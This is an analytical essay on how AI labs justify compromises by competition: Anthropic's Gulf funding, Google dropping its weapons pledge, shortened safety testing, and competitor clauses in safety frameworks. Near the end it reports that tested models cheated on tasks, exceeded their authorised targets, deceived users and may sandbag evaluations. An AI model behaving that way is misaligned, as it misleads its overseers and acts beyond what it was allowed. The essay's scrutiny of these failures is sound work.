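The need for Gulf money looked much more serious in July 2025 than it does now. Anthropic had raised $3.5 billion in its last round. Its run-rate revenue (recent sales projected over a year) was growing fast but had only just passed $5 billion by September. OpenAI was planning far larger projects. Amodei could not have known that investors would soon offer Anthropic almost as much as it asked for, so it was sensible for him to be reluctant to rule out a large source of capital.

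However, Anthropic quickly found other investors. ICONIQ, an American investment firm, led the $13 billion round that September. In November, Microsoft and Nvidia committed up to $15 billion between them. By the following February, Anthropic had expanded a round from about $20 billion to $30 billion. That increase was at least ten times the amount MGX was reportedly discussing, so Anthropic could have turned MGX down and still raised well over its original target.

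By autumn 2026, the argument that Anthropic needed Gulf money had become even weaker. Mowshowitz (2026) calculated in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. A little over a year after the memo, Anthropic had more unspent money than Amodei's lower estimate of all the capital in the Middle East.

Anthropic then received about $91.6 billion from its public offering, and existing shareholders who sold shares received the rest (Anthropic, 2026). Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia but none from the Gulf, bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price. Investors had ordered close to seven times the shares on offer, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Gulf News. Orders for a popular offering always exceed real demand, because investors ask for more than they expect to get, but even if real demand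 was far lower than the orders, Anthropic had plenty of other buyers.

Anthropic's best reply is that its bills are enormous. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the company has about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, spread over roughly two decades. A shortage of computing power is also expensive. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones. This spending helped turn a profit into an operating loss of $567 million. A company with more capital can sign long-term contracts earlier and pay less.

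That shows Anthropic needs a lot of capital, but not that any of it has to come from the Gulf. An investment of under $1 billion is about a tenth of one per cent of $895 billion. MGX may be worth more to Anthropic than the money it invests, because an extra bidder can push up the price other investors pay for shares. Even so, it is hard to believe that Anthropic would have stopped being a frontier lab without MGX. The case that Anthropic needed Gulf money would be stronger if Gulf investors' share of the Series F or Series H round was much larger than their share of the February round, but neither Anthropic nor the funds have disclosed figures that would show this.

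Taking Gulf money in the later rounds is harder to defend than the decision in Amodei's memo, which he made under uncertainty. By May 2026 much of that uncertainty had gone. Anthropic was raising $65 billion in a round led by American and Singaporean firms, and it again took money from both MGX and QIA. Early backers often negotiate a right to join later rounds, so Anthropic may have had little choice, but whether either fund had such a right is unknown. The public offering matters less, because anyone can buy shares once they trade on an exchange, so turning MGX away would have been mostly symbolic.

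### Money, data centres and democratic control

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that democracies "need to be able to set the terms" on which powerful AI enters the world, both to avoid being overpowered by authoritarian governments and to prevent human rights abuses inside authoritarian countries. Critics asked how this fitted with making such governments richer.

Anthropic answers by distinguishing money from hardware, and the distinction has considerable merit. A government with a large AI data centre on its territory might seize the chips, use them for its own models or try to steal the models running there. It could also threaten to cut off the power during a dispute. A minority shareholder can do none of this. It receives a share of the company's value and, if it has votes, has fewer than the founders. On a narrow reading of Amodei's principle, a passive stake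 still leaves democracies setting the terms.

The problem is that MGX invests in computing infrastructure, so its profits from Anthropic could pay for more hardware. With its partners, it has acquired Aligned Data Centers and committed a further $5 billion to expanding it. It is also planning up to 3 gigawatts of computing capacity in France with the AI developer Mistral and the French state investment bank. MGX's first fund closed with $49 billion in commitments, so a $20 billion gain on Anthropic would equal two-fifths of that fund. MGX won't realize the gain until it sells its shares, but it can probably borrow against them or use them to help raise new money.

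Anthropic's contribution to this enrichment is the difference between MGX's return on its Anthropic shares and what it would have earned by investing the money elsewhere. MGX would surely have invested it in AI anyway, perhaps in more OpenAI or xAI shares, and made a profit on those. The difference may be large, since Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion to $965 billion between February and May 2026 alone, but it is smaller than the headline figure of $20 billion.

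Critics also worry about influence that does not depend on votes. An investor who may be needed for the next round can ask for favours, such as a data centre, a sales deal or private lobbying of the US government on chip exports. Anthropic refuses to sell its models to Chinese-controlled firms, so it clearly believes that ownership by an authoritarian state can matter even when a business relationship looks ordinary. But this worry is in tension with the other main criticism, that Anthropic did not need MGX's money. The more Anthropic depended on the money, the stronger its necessity defence, but the more leverage MGX would have. On the available figures, Anthropic seems to have had little need for it, which makes the compromise less necessary than Amodei claimed and also less dangerous than his critics feared.

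That could change if the market declines. The money Anthropic had on hand in October and the proceeds of the offering come to roughly $250 billion, and it has promised to spend more than three times that. It expects to pay most of the difference out of revenue. If revenue fell short while other investors were pulling back, the Gulf funds might be among the few able to invest enough. If they asked for chips in return, Anthropic would find it much harder to keep to the limit in Amodei's memo.

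## Google removes its pledge on weapons and surveillance

In February 2025, Google deleted its promise not to build AI for weapons. Its executives appealed to competition between countries, arguing that democracies should lead the world in AI. Google never had a good claim to need military contracts to stay at the frontier, because its other businesses could fund its AI.

### The promises of 2014 and 2018

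Google made the pledge after employees protested its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon contract under which it supplied AI to identify objects in drone footage. More than 4,600 employees signed a petition against the work and at least 13 resigned, according to TechSpot. Google decided not to renew the contract. Days later, in June 2018, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI principles, AP reported at the time.

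In the principles, Google listed four kinds of application that it would not design or deploy:

1. Technologies likely to cause overall harm.
2. Weapons, and anything else meant chiefly to injure people or to help directly in injuring them.
3. Surveillance technologies that violate internationally accepted norms.
4. Technologies whose purpose goes against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

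The list was less strict than it looks. The exclusion for overall harm let Google go ahead despite a material risk if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The weapons exclusion depended on a technology's principal purpose, so it might well have allowed a general-purpose model that a targeting team used. Google also said it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

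Still, the principles led Google to drop a bid for a $10 billion contract in 2018, according to *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), an essay by Alex Turner, a research scientist who resigned over the company's military work.

DeepMind had an older and broader promise. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner quotes DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis as saying that Google's 2014 acquisition agreement barred any use of the lab's technology for "military or intelligence purposes". That would have excluded even the cybersecurity work for armed forces that Google allowed itself in 2018. Google now sells DeepMind's Gemini models to the US military. The agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the condition expired or was waived, or who could have enforced it.

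### What Google deleted and the reason it gave

On 4 February 2025, Google removed the whole list of exclusions. Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, explained the revision in a blog post, *Responsible AI*. They cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and said that democracies should lead. They also said that companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security.

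Hassabis and Manyika did not mention in their post that the revision removed the promises on weapons and surveillance. When the news agency AFP asked about the change, a Google spokesperson referred it to that post (AFP in Fortune, 2025). So Google gave its competitive reason straight away but did not say openly what it was giving up, which METR's standard would require it to do.

Google replaced the exclusions with broad commitments to bold innovation, responsible development and collaboration. It also said it would stay consistent with international law and human rights, and assess whether the benefits of specific work substantially outweighed the risks. In 2018 that balancing test had qualified only one of the four exclusions, but it now applied to all of Google's AI work. Employees can therefore no longer object to a weapons project by pointing to the list. Someone at Google has to weigh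 each project's benefits against its risks, and outsiders rarely see that assessment.

Ten days later, Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025) reported a fuller defence. Hassabis said that capable models were no longer confined to a few companies and that much of the technology was "commoditized". He also said that Western democratic values were under threat and that Google was "duty bound" to help where it was "uniquely suited". These reasons are in tension. If anyone can get a comparable model, Google prevents little harm by refusing to supply one, but a democratic government also loses little when Google refuses. The duty to help is strongest where Google has something that other suppliers lack, and in those cases Google cannot argue that the technology is widely available.

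### When the rival is a state

Hassabis and Manyika were concerned with the position of democracies among states, whereas the usual competitive-necessity defence concerns a lab's position among other labs. In the inequality, b becomes how much a democratic lead in AI reduces risk, and g becomes how much Google's military work raises the chance of that lead. Google's market share and wealth do not enter into the inequality, so the argument cannot be answered by saying that Google was rich enough to refuse the work, as one can say of Anthropic and its later Gulf investors.

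This makes the argument stronger in one respect, because an authoritarian army with much better AI than its opponents could do harm that a rival company with a better chatbot could not. This also gives a lab a reason to work with a government, which a race for customers does not.

The argument about competing with hostile states is much harder to test than one about rival labs, because outsiders know much less about foreign military programmes. Hassabis and Manyika also didn't say how large a lead would be enough, or name any project that the 2018 exclusions had prevented. A company can make the same argument whether it is ahead or behind, for as long as a hostile state has an AI programme.

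The parts of Google's justification that outsiders can check do not support the deletion well. Hassabis told Axios that Google could help defend against cyber and biological attacks that use AI, but Google had expressly kept cybersecurity work open in 2018, and none of the four exclusions ruled out defending people against disease. His reasons also do little to explain why Google needed to drop the surveillance exclusion. Democracies can presumably compete with authoritarian states without surveillance that breaks internationally accepted norms, and avoiding it is supposed to be part of what distinguishes them from those states.

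The US military also had other suppliers. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported that the Pentagon gave AI contracts to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. Google later said it was proud to belong to "a broad consortium" of companies serving national security (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, Washington Examiner, 2026). If one member declines some of the work, the others can do it, so g was probably small. A defender could reply that the military would get nothing if every lab reasoned this way. That is true, but OpenAI and xAI were plainly not reasoning this way.

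Turner objects that even if every premise about authoritarian states were right, the argument would not justify unrestricted sales, because Google could supply the uses that help democracies and refuse the rest. He wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms that would allow missile defence but exclude autonomous targeting without human control. He says Hassabis referred it to senior policy staff, who never gave Turner an assessment. The Pentagon might well have rejected such terms, since it was then punishing Anthropic for insisting on limits, but there is no sign that Google tried them.

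Rival states may respond to American companies' military work by speeding up their own, which would create a race between militaries like the one between companies. In the same week that he defended the revision, Hassabis warned that AI becomes harder to keep safe the more it turns into a race, according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025).

### Objections from rights groups and staff

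Human rights groups objected at once. Human Rights Watch predicted a "race to the bottom" in *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) and warned that armed forces relying on faulty data and flawed calculations would put civilians at greater risk. It admitted that nobody knew how closely Google had followed the old principles, but said employees had at least been able to cite them. It also argued that if a company can drop its prohibitions so suddenly, voluntary rules are no substitute for law, a point that holds whatever Google's motives were.

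Hassabis replied that nothing important had changed, telling Axios that Google's values and intent were the same. When Time asked him about the 2014 agreement in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, he said the principles had not changed either. Turner answers that Hassabis cannot both remove the prohibitions and say that nothing has changed. The most charitable reading is that Hassabis thinks of the principles as a habit of weighing benefits against harms, which Google already had in 2018. But if the prohibitions added nothing to that habit, Google had no need to delete them.

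Staff protests grew when the Pentagon began asking for much broader rights to use AI. In April 2026, nearly 600 employees signed an open letter against a deal for classified work. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune's sources inside and outside the company said employees had lost much of the leverage they had in the dispute over Maven.

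Several people then resigned, including a Google director (Collins, 2026, *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*) and Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had joined to work on electricity grids. The researcher Andreas Kirsch, who also left, told the BBC that Google's oversight of military and classified uses was not meaningful or sufficient. Google responded that it reviews public-sector contracts against its AI principles and acceptable-use policies (EconoTimes, 2026, *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*). That response is weaker now that the principles no longer list things Google will not do.

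### Google's defence work before and after

Google was doing contentious military work well before it changed its principles. According to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), Google provides AI tools to Israel's military and leading weapons manufacturers under a contract called Project Nimbus. The Intercept, which published Biddle's article, was reporting on Nimbus by July 2022. Google could perhaps have argued that injury is not the principal purpose of general-purpose cloud tools. If so, the old exclusions allowed much of what Google's critics thought they prevented.

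In May 2025, less than four months after the revision, Google Cloud announced that it had clearance to run classified Pentagon workloads and that customers could use Gemini at the Top Secret level. Such clearances usually take a long time, so Google probably started the process while the exclusions were still in force.

The July 2025 contracts were worth up to $200 million for each company. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage", with applications ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". The sum was small for Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, but a first contract can lead to much larger ones.

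In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a chatbot platform that ran on Gemini. It had 80,000 users at launch and 1.5 million a day six months later (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). In March 2026, Google added AI agents for the Pentagon's three million staff, but only for unclassified work (IBTimes UK, *Incredibly Ashamed*). The 2018 principles would have allowed much of this, because a chatbot for office work is not a weapon.

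On 27 April 2026, Google signed a deal that amended its existing Pentagon contract to allow classified use, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The agreement covers "any lawful government purpose", according to a source who spoke to The Information, whose story was relayed in Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026). Many weapons and some kinds of mass surveillance are lawful, so Google could hardly have signed those terms while publicly promising to stay out of both.

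Accounts of the limits in the deal differ. The BBC reported that it restricts domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons and requires appropriate human oversight. Turner says that the relevant passage only says what the AI "should not" do and is not binding, which would make it weaker than OpenAI's contract. Both may be describing the same words, but the amended contract is not public. Turner adds that Google cannot weigh the benefits and harms of a use it never learns about, and the government is unlikely to tell it what happens on a classified network. If he is right, Google has accepted terms that prevent it from properly applying the test that replaced its pledge.

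Google has kept some limits in practice. Turner acknowledges that the company stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently because of an ethics review. It seems that Google will still refuse some obvious weapons projects but will sell a general-purpose model without controlling how the military uses it.

So the 2025 revision partly recorded a change that Google had already made, since the company was working for armed forces under the old principles and could have continued. The revision's main effect came nearly fifteen months later, when the Pentagon asked for terms and Google no longer had the old list as a public reason to refuse them. According to a New York Times report that Turner quotes, some officials still doubted in March 2026 that they could rely on Google because it had abandoned Maven, so the promise evidently still affected how they saw the company after Google had withdrawn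 it.

The US military's need for Google in particular has since weakened. On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon announced that ChatGPT and xAI's chatbot, Grok, were joining Gemini on GenAI.mil (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Google could restore a narrow exclusion for weapons without leaving the military short of AI.

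## Faster releases and shorter safety testing at OpenAI and Google

Before releasing a model, a lab tests whether the model helps with dangerous tasks, whether users can get around its safeguards and whether it deceives people. The lab usually publishes the results in a document called a system card or model card. To respond quickly to a rival, a lab can shorten the tests or publish the results late. Outsiders find shorter tests harder to judge than a new investor or a deleted pledge, because they rarely know how long a lab tested a model or what longer tests would have found.

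### GPT-4o and the response to DeepSeek

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet the launch date. Anonymous sources told the paper that the company had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. An OpenAI spokesperson admitted that the launch had been stressful for staff but denied that the company had cut corners. OpenAI published the system card on 8 August, almost three months after the launch. In it, the company rated the model's overall risk as medium, a level at which its framework allowed release.

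The date suggests, but doesn't prove, that OpenAI wanted to upstage Google. If so, OpenAI hurried its testers to gain a few days of publicity, which is very unlikely to have determined whether it stayed at the frontier.

In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best at a much lower price. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on X that it was "invigorating to have a new competitor" and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". He did not say which ones, or whether their testing would be shortened. A lab can also bring a launch forward without cutting testing, by finishing the product sooner or leaving out features.

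On 2 February, OpenAI launched Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) pointed out that OpenAI published the system card weeks after the launch. It is unclear whether Deep Research was one of the releases that Altman had brought forward.

### Days to test o3 and no report for GPT-4.1

The most serious claims about testing time came from the Financial Times in April 2025. According to The Decoder's summary, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with o3, OpenAI's new reasoning model. The newspaper's sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that one current tester called the change "reckless".

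The sources were anonymous, but METR, one of OpenAI's testing partners, supported part of their account. TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time* reports that METR said it had "relatively little time" with o3, and less than it had with o1, an earlier model.

The comparison with GPT-4 probably exaggerates the decline. GPT-4 was a large jump in ability, and for much of its testing period OpenAI had no close rival with a public chatbot. Labs also had far fewer ready-made tests in 2022. Still, these reasons do not explain why METR had less time to test o3 than it had for o1, which OpenAI had released only a few months before.

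The Financial Times also reported two ways in which the tests had become less thorough. One concerned fine-tuning, in which testers train a copy of the model further on specialist data, for example in biology, to find out how dangerous someone could deliberately make it. OpenAI had committed to such tests but, according to the newspaper, had run them only on older, less capable models. Outsiders could partly check this, because OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini gave a fine-tuned result for GPT-4o and none for newer models.

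The other complaint was that OpenAI tested unfinished versions of a model, called checkpoints, and then released a later version. A former member of its technical staff called this bad practice.

OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, that automation had made its tests more efficient, and that there was no standard requirement for methods such as fine-tuning. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

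Automation works well for tests that consist of thousands of questions, since a computer can run them overnight. It helps less with tests that depend on people, such as measuring how much a model helps novices with laboratory work, or giving experts time to invent new attacks. The Financial Times quoted a GPT-4 tester who said that some dangerous abilities were found only two months into testing. If that is typical, a tester who has a week with a model will miss some dangerous abilities, however fast the automated tests run.

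On 14 April 2025, three days after that story, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that it was "not a frontier model" (AllSides, 2025). OpenAI argued that o3 and o4-mini beat it on many benchmarks, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025). Neither model was public yet, but OpenAI released both two days later, with a system card.

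The reason has some merit, because a weaker model adds little to the risk that stronger ones already pose. But a less capable model can still have worse safeguards, and a safety report covers both capabilities and safeguards. OpenAI did not cite competition as a reason for omitting the report. In the same week, it published a new version of its Preparedness Framework that lets it lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

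### The code red of December 2025

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025 and added it to its search engine the same day. Fortune (2025), citing The Information, reported that Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff on 1 December and said it was "a critical time for ChatGPT". Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) confirmed the memo through its own sources.

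Altman also told staff that a new reasoning model beat Gemini 3 in internal tests and could ship the following week, according to The Decoder's *Altman memo*. The Verge then reported that OpenAI had moved the launch of GPT-5.2 forward to 9 December from later in the month, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI Reportedly Accelerates GPT-5.2 Release Following CEO's 'Code Red' Alert*. OpenAI released the model on 11 December, less than a month after GPT-5.1.

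Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, denied that the code red had set GPT-5.2's release date. She said it "helps with the release" but that the model had been in development for many months. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, noted that some business customers had been trying GPT-5.2 for several weeks, so OpenAI must have finished it before Altman's memo. Fortune (2025) reported that Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, described a code red as a standard way for companies to sharpen their focus.

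Simo and The Verge could both be right, because OpenAI may have finished the model before the memo and still brought the launch forward, by three weeks at most. Nobody has reported that it cut safety tests to do so, and it published a safety document on the day of the launch. But the business customers were testing how well the model did their work, so the weeks they spent with it are poor evidence of how long anyone looked for dangers.

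In his memo, Altman also told staff to postpone other projects, including autonomous agents. Agents are arguably riskier than a better chatbot because they act without a person approving each step. If so, competition briefly delayed one of OpenAI's riskier products while speeding up work on a safer one.

The episode is good evidence that rivals respond to each other. Google had reportedly declared its own code red after ChatGPT's launch three years earlier. So when a leading lab rushes out a strong model, the harm from rivals' responses (s in the inequality) is unlikely to be zero.

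### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". It published no model card. Google had promised at the White House in July 2023 to publish a safety report for every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art. It made similar promises to the G7 later that year and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

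On 2 April, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the model had been tested before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google published the six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, three weeks after the launch. Google said in the card that it would publish a detailed technical report only after the 2.5 series became generally available. That report came out in late June.

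Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate," according to Fortune. Tulsee Doshi, who runs Gemini products, told TechCrunch that Google considered the model experimental and wanted feedback before a full release. But the public could already use it, and a safety report is most useful when people start using a model, even one the company calls experimental.

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, saw two possible explanations for the late, sparse model card. Google might not have finished its safety tests, or it might have finished them and decided to withhold the results until the full release. Google has never said how long it tested the model, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

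In August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of a "troubling breach of trust" in an open letter published by the activist group PauseAI. They asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to publish the dates of its tests. Google replied that outside testers, including the UK government's AI Security Institute, had examined Gemini 2.5. It had declined to answer a question about this in April.

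### The Gemini 4 releases

By 2026 Google was struggling with delays instead. Pichai said in May that the next major model would arrive in June, but it never came out. According to Axios, poor morale at Google DeepMind was part of the reason, so caution alone does not explain the delay. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the next flagship on 30 September, nearly a year after Gemini 3.

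Google first gave Argon only to a group of trusted cybersecurity defenders. Mills's *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (2026) reported that the company promised wider access after more testing and took part in the US government's voluntary review of new models. On 13 October, Google explained its precautions in Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). The same month, it published its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which runs to more than 90 pages, a great improvement on the earlier six. The report covers outside testing for weapons, hacking and manipulation, and whether the model deliberately underperforms in tests.

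Google then sped up its releases. It announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon*, 2026) and released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. The independent tester Artificial Analysis counted Neon as Google's fourth model in seven weeks. A lab can reuse tests and safeguards from one related model to the next, which makes a quick series less alarming. It is unclear how long Google tested Carbon or Neon.

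### Who blamed competition

| Model | Testing time | Main safety document | Who linked the timing to rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | One week for catastrophic risks, reportedly | Almost three months later | Outsiders, from the date |
| Deep Research, February 2025 | Unknown | Weeks later | Altman, about unnamed releases |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Unknown | Three weeks later, with a longer report in June | Outside critics |
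| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | Unknown | None | Nobody directly |
| o3, April 2025 | Days for some testers, reportedly | Same day | Anonymous sources |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Unknown | Same day | Reporters' sources, which OpenAI disputed |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026 | Unknown | Within about a month | Nobody directly |

Only Altman's remark about DeepSeek is a clear case of a company citing competition, and he sounded pleased to have it. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Fortune that the pressure to be first had grown and that safety standards were falling across the industry. Bankston blamed a "competitive rush to dominate the field". Both were interpreting the companies' actions and did not claim inside knowledge.

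When Dario Amodei sought investment from the Gulf, he admitted it had a downside and argued that Anthropic had to accept it. OpenAI and Google have mostly denied that their faster releases and shorter safety testing had a downside, so outsiders have no justification to evaluate.

### The case for gradual release

OpenAI has a more general defence of frequent releases, which it calls iterative deployment. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), it argued that releasing a series of improving models gives people, governments and institutions time to understand the technology and adapt to it. They would have no such warning if a lab developed a much stronger model in secret and released it all at once. A lab also learns from real use, because millions of users will try things that no tester thought of. If each model is only slightly better than the last, each surprise should be small enough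 to correct.

This argument is serious, and it can even justify shorter tests. Suppose a lab releases one greatly improved model a year and tests it for 24 weeks. If it instead releases twelve slightly improved models and tests each for two weeks, the total is still 24 weeks. But some tests cannot be divided up. If a flaw takes two months to find, twelve separate two-week tests will miss it unless testers can continue the same line of work from one model to the next.

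The argument also depends on mistakes being reversible. OpenAI can withdraw a chatbot that flatters people, but withdrawing a model doesn't help once its instructions have helped someone make a weapon. A lab has to find the worst risks before release, because learning about them from real use would mean waiting for a disaster.

Iterative deployment also does not justify late safety reports. Society can adapt to a model only if it knows what the model can do, so a lab that relies on this argument should publish its safety results when it releases the model. The argument also supports smaller steps between models, but a lab that responds to a rival takes the same steps sooner, which leaves society less time to adapt between them.

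### Whether speed made the models less safe

To show that a rushed release made a model less safe, researchers would need to find a fault that the omitted tests would have caught, and show that the lab would then have fixed it or delayed the release. So far there are only individual cases. A good study would compare several models of similar ability, some tested for months and some for days. Labs could make this possible by publishing the dates and hours of testing for each model.

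OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. Soon afterwards, SplxAI, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, reported that the model was three times more likely than its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow misuse, according to CyberScoop. SplxAI ran its tests within weeks, so OpenAI could have run similar ones before the release. Perhaps it did and thought the results acceptable, but outsiders can't tell without a report. SplxAI sells this kind of testing, which gives it a reason to publicise alarming results.

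In the same month, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users and encourage bad ideas. It began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI later explained that the update had done well in automated tests and user trials, but some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no specific test for flattery. Longer testing might have produced evidence to support the experts' concern, but OpenAI released the update despite their warning. It has not said that a rival's plans influenced the decision.

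Some families suing OpenAI over suicides allege that it compressed months of GPT-4o testing into a week to beat Google. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, and more time would plausibly help testers notice such a fault. But the week of tests that The Washington Post described covered catastrophic risks such as weapons. Those tests would probably have missed how the model treats a suicidal person, however long they lasted. The link between the short testing period and the deaths is unproven.

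A case from 2026 suggests that time is sometimes not the main problem. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and caught it cheating on tasks more often than any public model it had evaluated in the same way. OpenAI had given METR the final checkpoint, a version without safeguards, and access to the model's raw reasoning, much better access than critics had described in 2025. OpenAI released the model anyway, at first to a small group. That September, OpenAI disclosed in its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement that Sol, without its production safeguards, had gone beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases on a new test. OpenAI had designed the test in response to an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Extra weeks with the old tests might not have produced that figure, though METR's findings already pointed to a related problem.

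METR has also warned that testing a model's abilities before release is not enough to manage the risk, The Decoder reported. A model can do damage while only its developer is using it, and a longer wait before release does not prevent that.

### What waiting has cost in 2026

OpenAI released new models quickly in September 2026. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September with the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a group that studies deception in AI. Two smaller models followed later that month, and the company planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October (Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, 2026).

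OpenAI then cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, confirming on 28 September that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was highly deceptive and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them. OpenAI made the decision during an intense race, two days before Google announced Argon. The cancellation is hard to reconcile with the idea that the company always puts speed first, and it shows that OpenAI's tests, whatever their length, could still stop a launch.

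The cancellation delayed OpenAI only briefly. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November, seven weeks later. Google had gone nearly a year without a new flagship and missed its own June date, yet it reported that Argon beat GPT-6 Astra on several benchmarks. Google can withstand a long wait better than most, and both companies surely lost some customers. But if both labs stayed at the frontier after delays of seven weeks and several months, an extra fortnight of testing is unlikely to make a lab fall behind. In the inequality, g is close to zero for most single release dates, which makes competitive necessity a poor excuse for a rushed test. The excuse is stronger for a permanent change of pace, because a lab that waits longer for every model would fall further behind.

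Governments can reduce even that disadvantage by making every lab wait. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that created a voluntary 30-day review of models before release, with no power to block them, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Later that month, Altman told staff that GPT-5.6 would go to a small group first at the government's request, The Information reported. He said officials would approve access "customer by customer" during the preview, so the review had more force in practice than "voluntary" implies. Anthropic had already limited access to its model Mythos in April.

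A shared delay fits the constrained-actor account, since labs accepted a wait they might not have chosen alone. However, outsiders cannot judge how thorough the reviews are, because the White House has not published the testing framework it finalised in August (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In September, the White House also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let US officials review new models before the UK AI Security Institute tests them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The British testers will have less time unless the labs delay their releases to match.

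## Clauses that let a lab lower its safeguards if a rival does

Between October 2024 and April 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each published a competitor clause in their safety frameworks, which lets the lab lower its safeguards if a rival goes ahead without comparable ones. The labs thus gave competition as a possible reason in advance, though OpenAI and Google rarely told outsiders that a rival was the reason for a hurried release.

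Labs usually defend a compromise by saying they need it to compete. The case for these clauses depends mainly on the claim that lowering safeguards would do little direct harm. The reasoning is that if a rival's model already gives a terrorist the same help, weaker safeguards on a second model do almost no extra damage.

### How the labs worded their clauses

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) collects the relevant passages from safety frameworks. It was written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research non-profit in London. Of the thirteen organisations that had published a framework by October 2025, at least six, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, compared their own models' risks with those of competitors' models in some way.

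| Framework | What would trigger the clause | What the lab must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe | Consult government authorities |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
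| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other organisations do not adopt similar protocols | Nothing specific |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival develops or releases a model with dangerous capabilities, without comparable safeguards | Confirm this rigorously, add no meaningful risk, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Other public models are as capable and have weaker safeguards | Review the risk internally |

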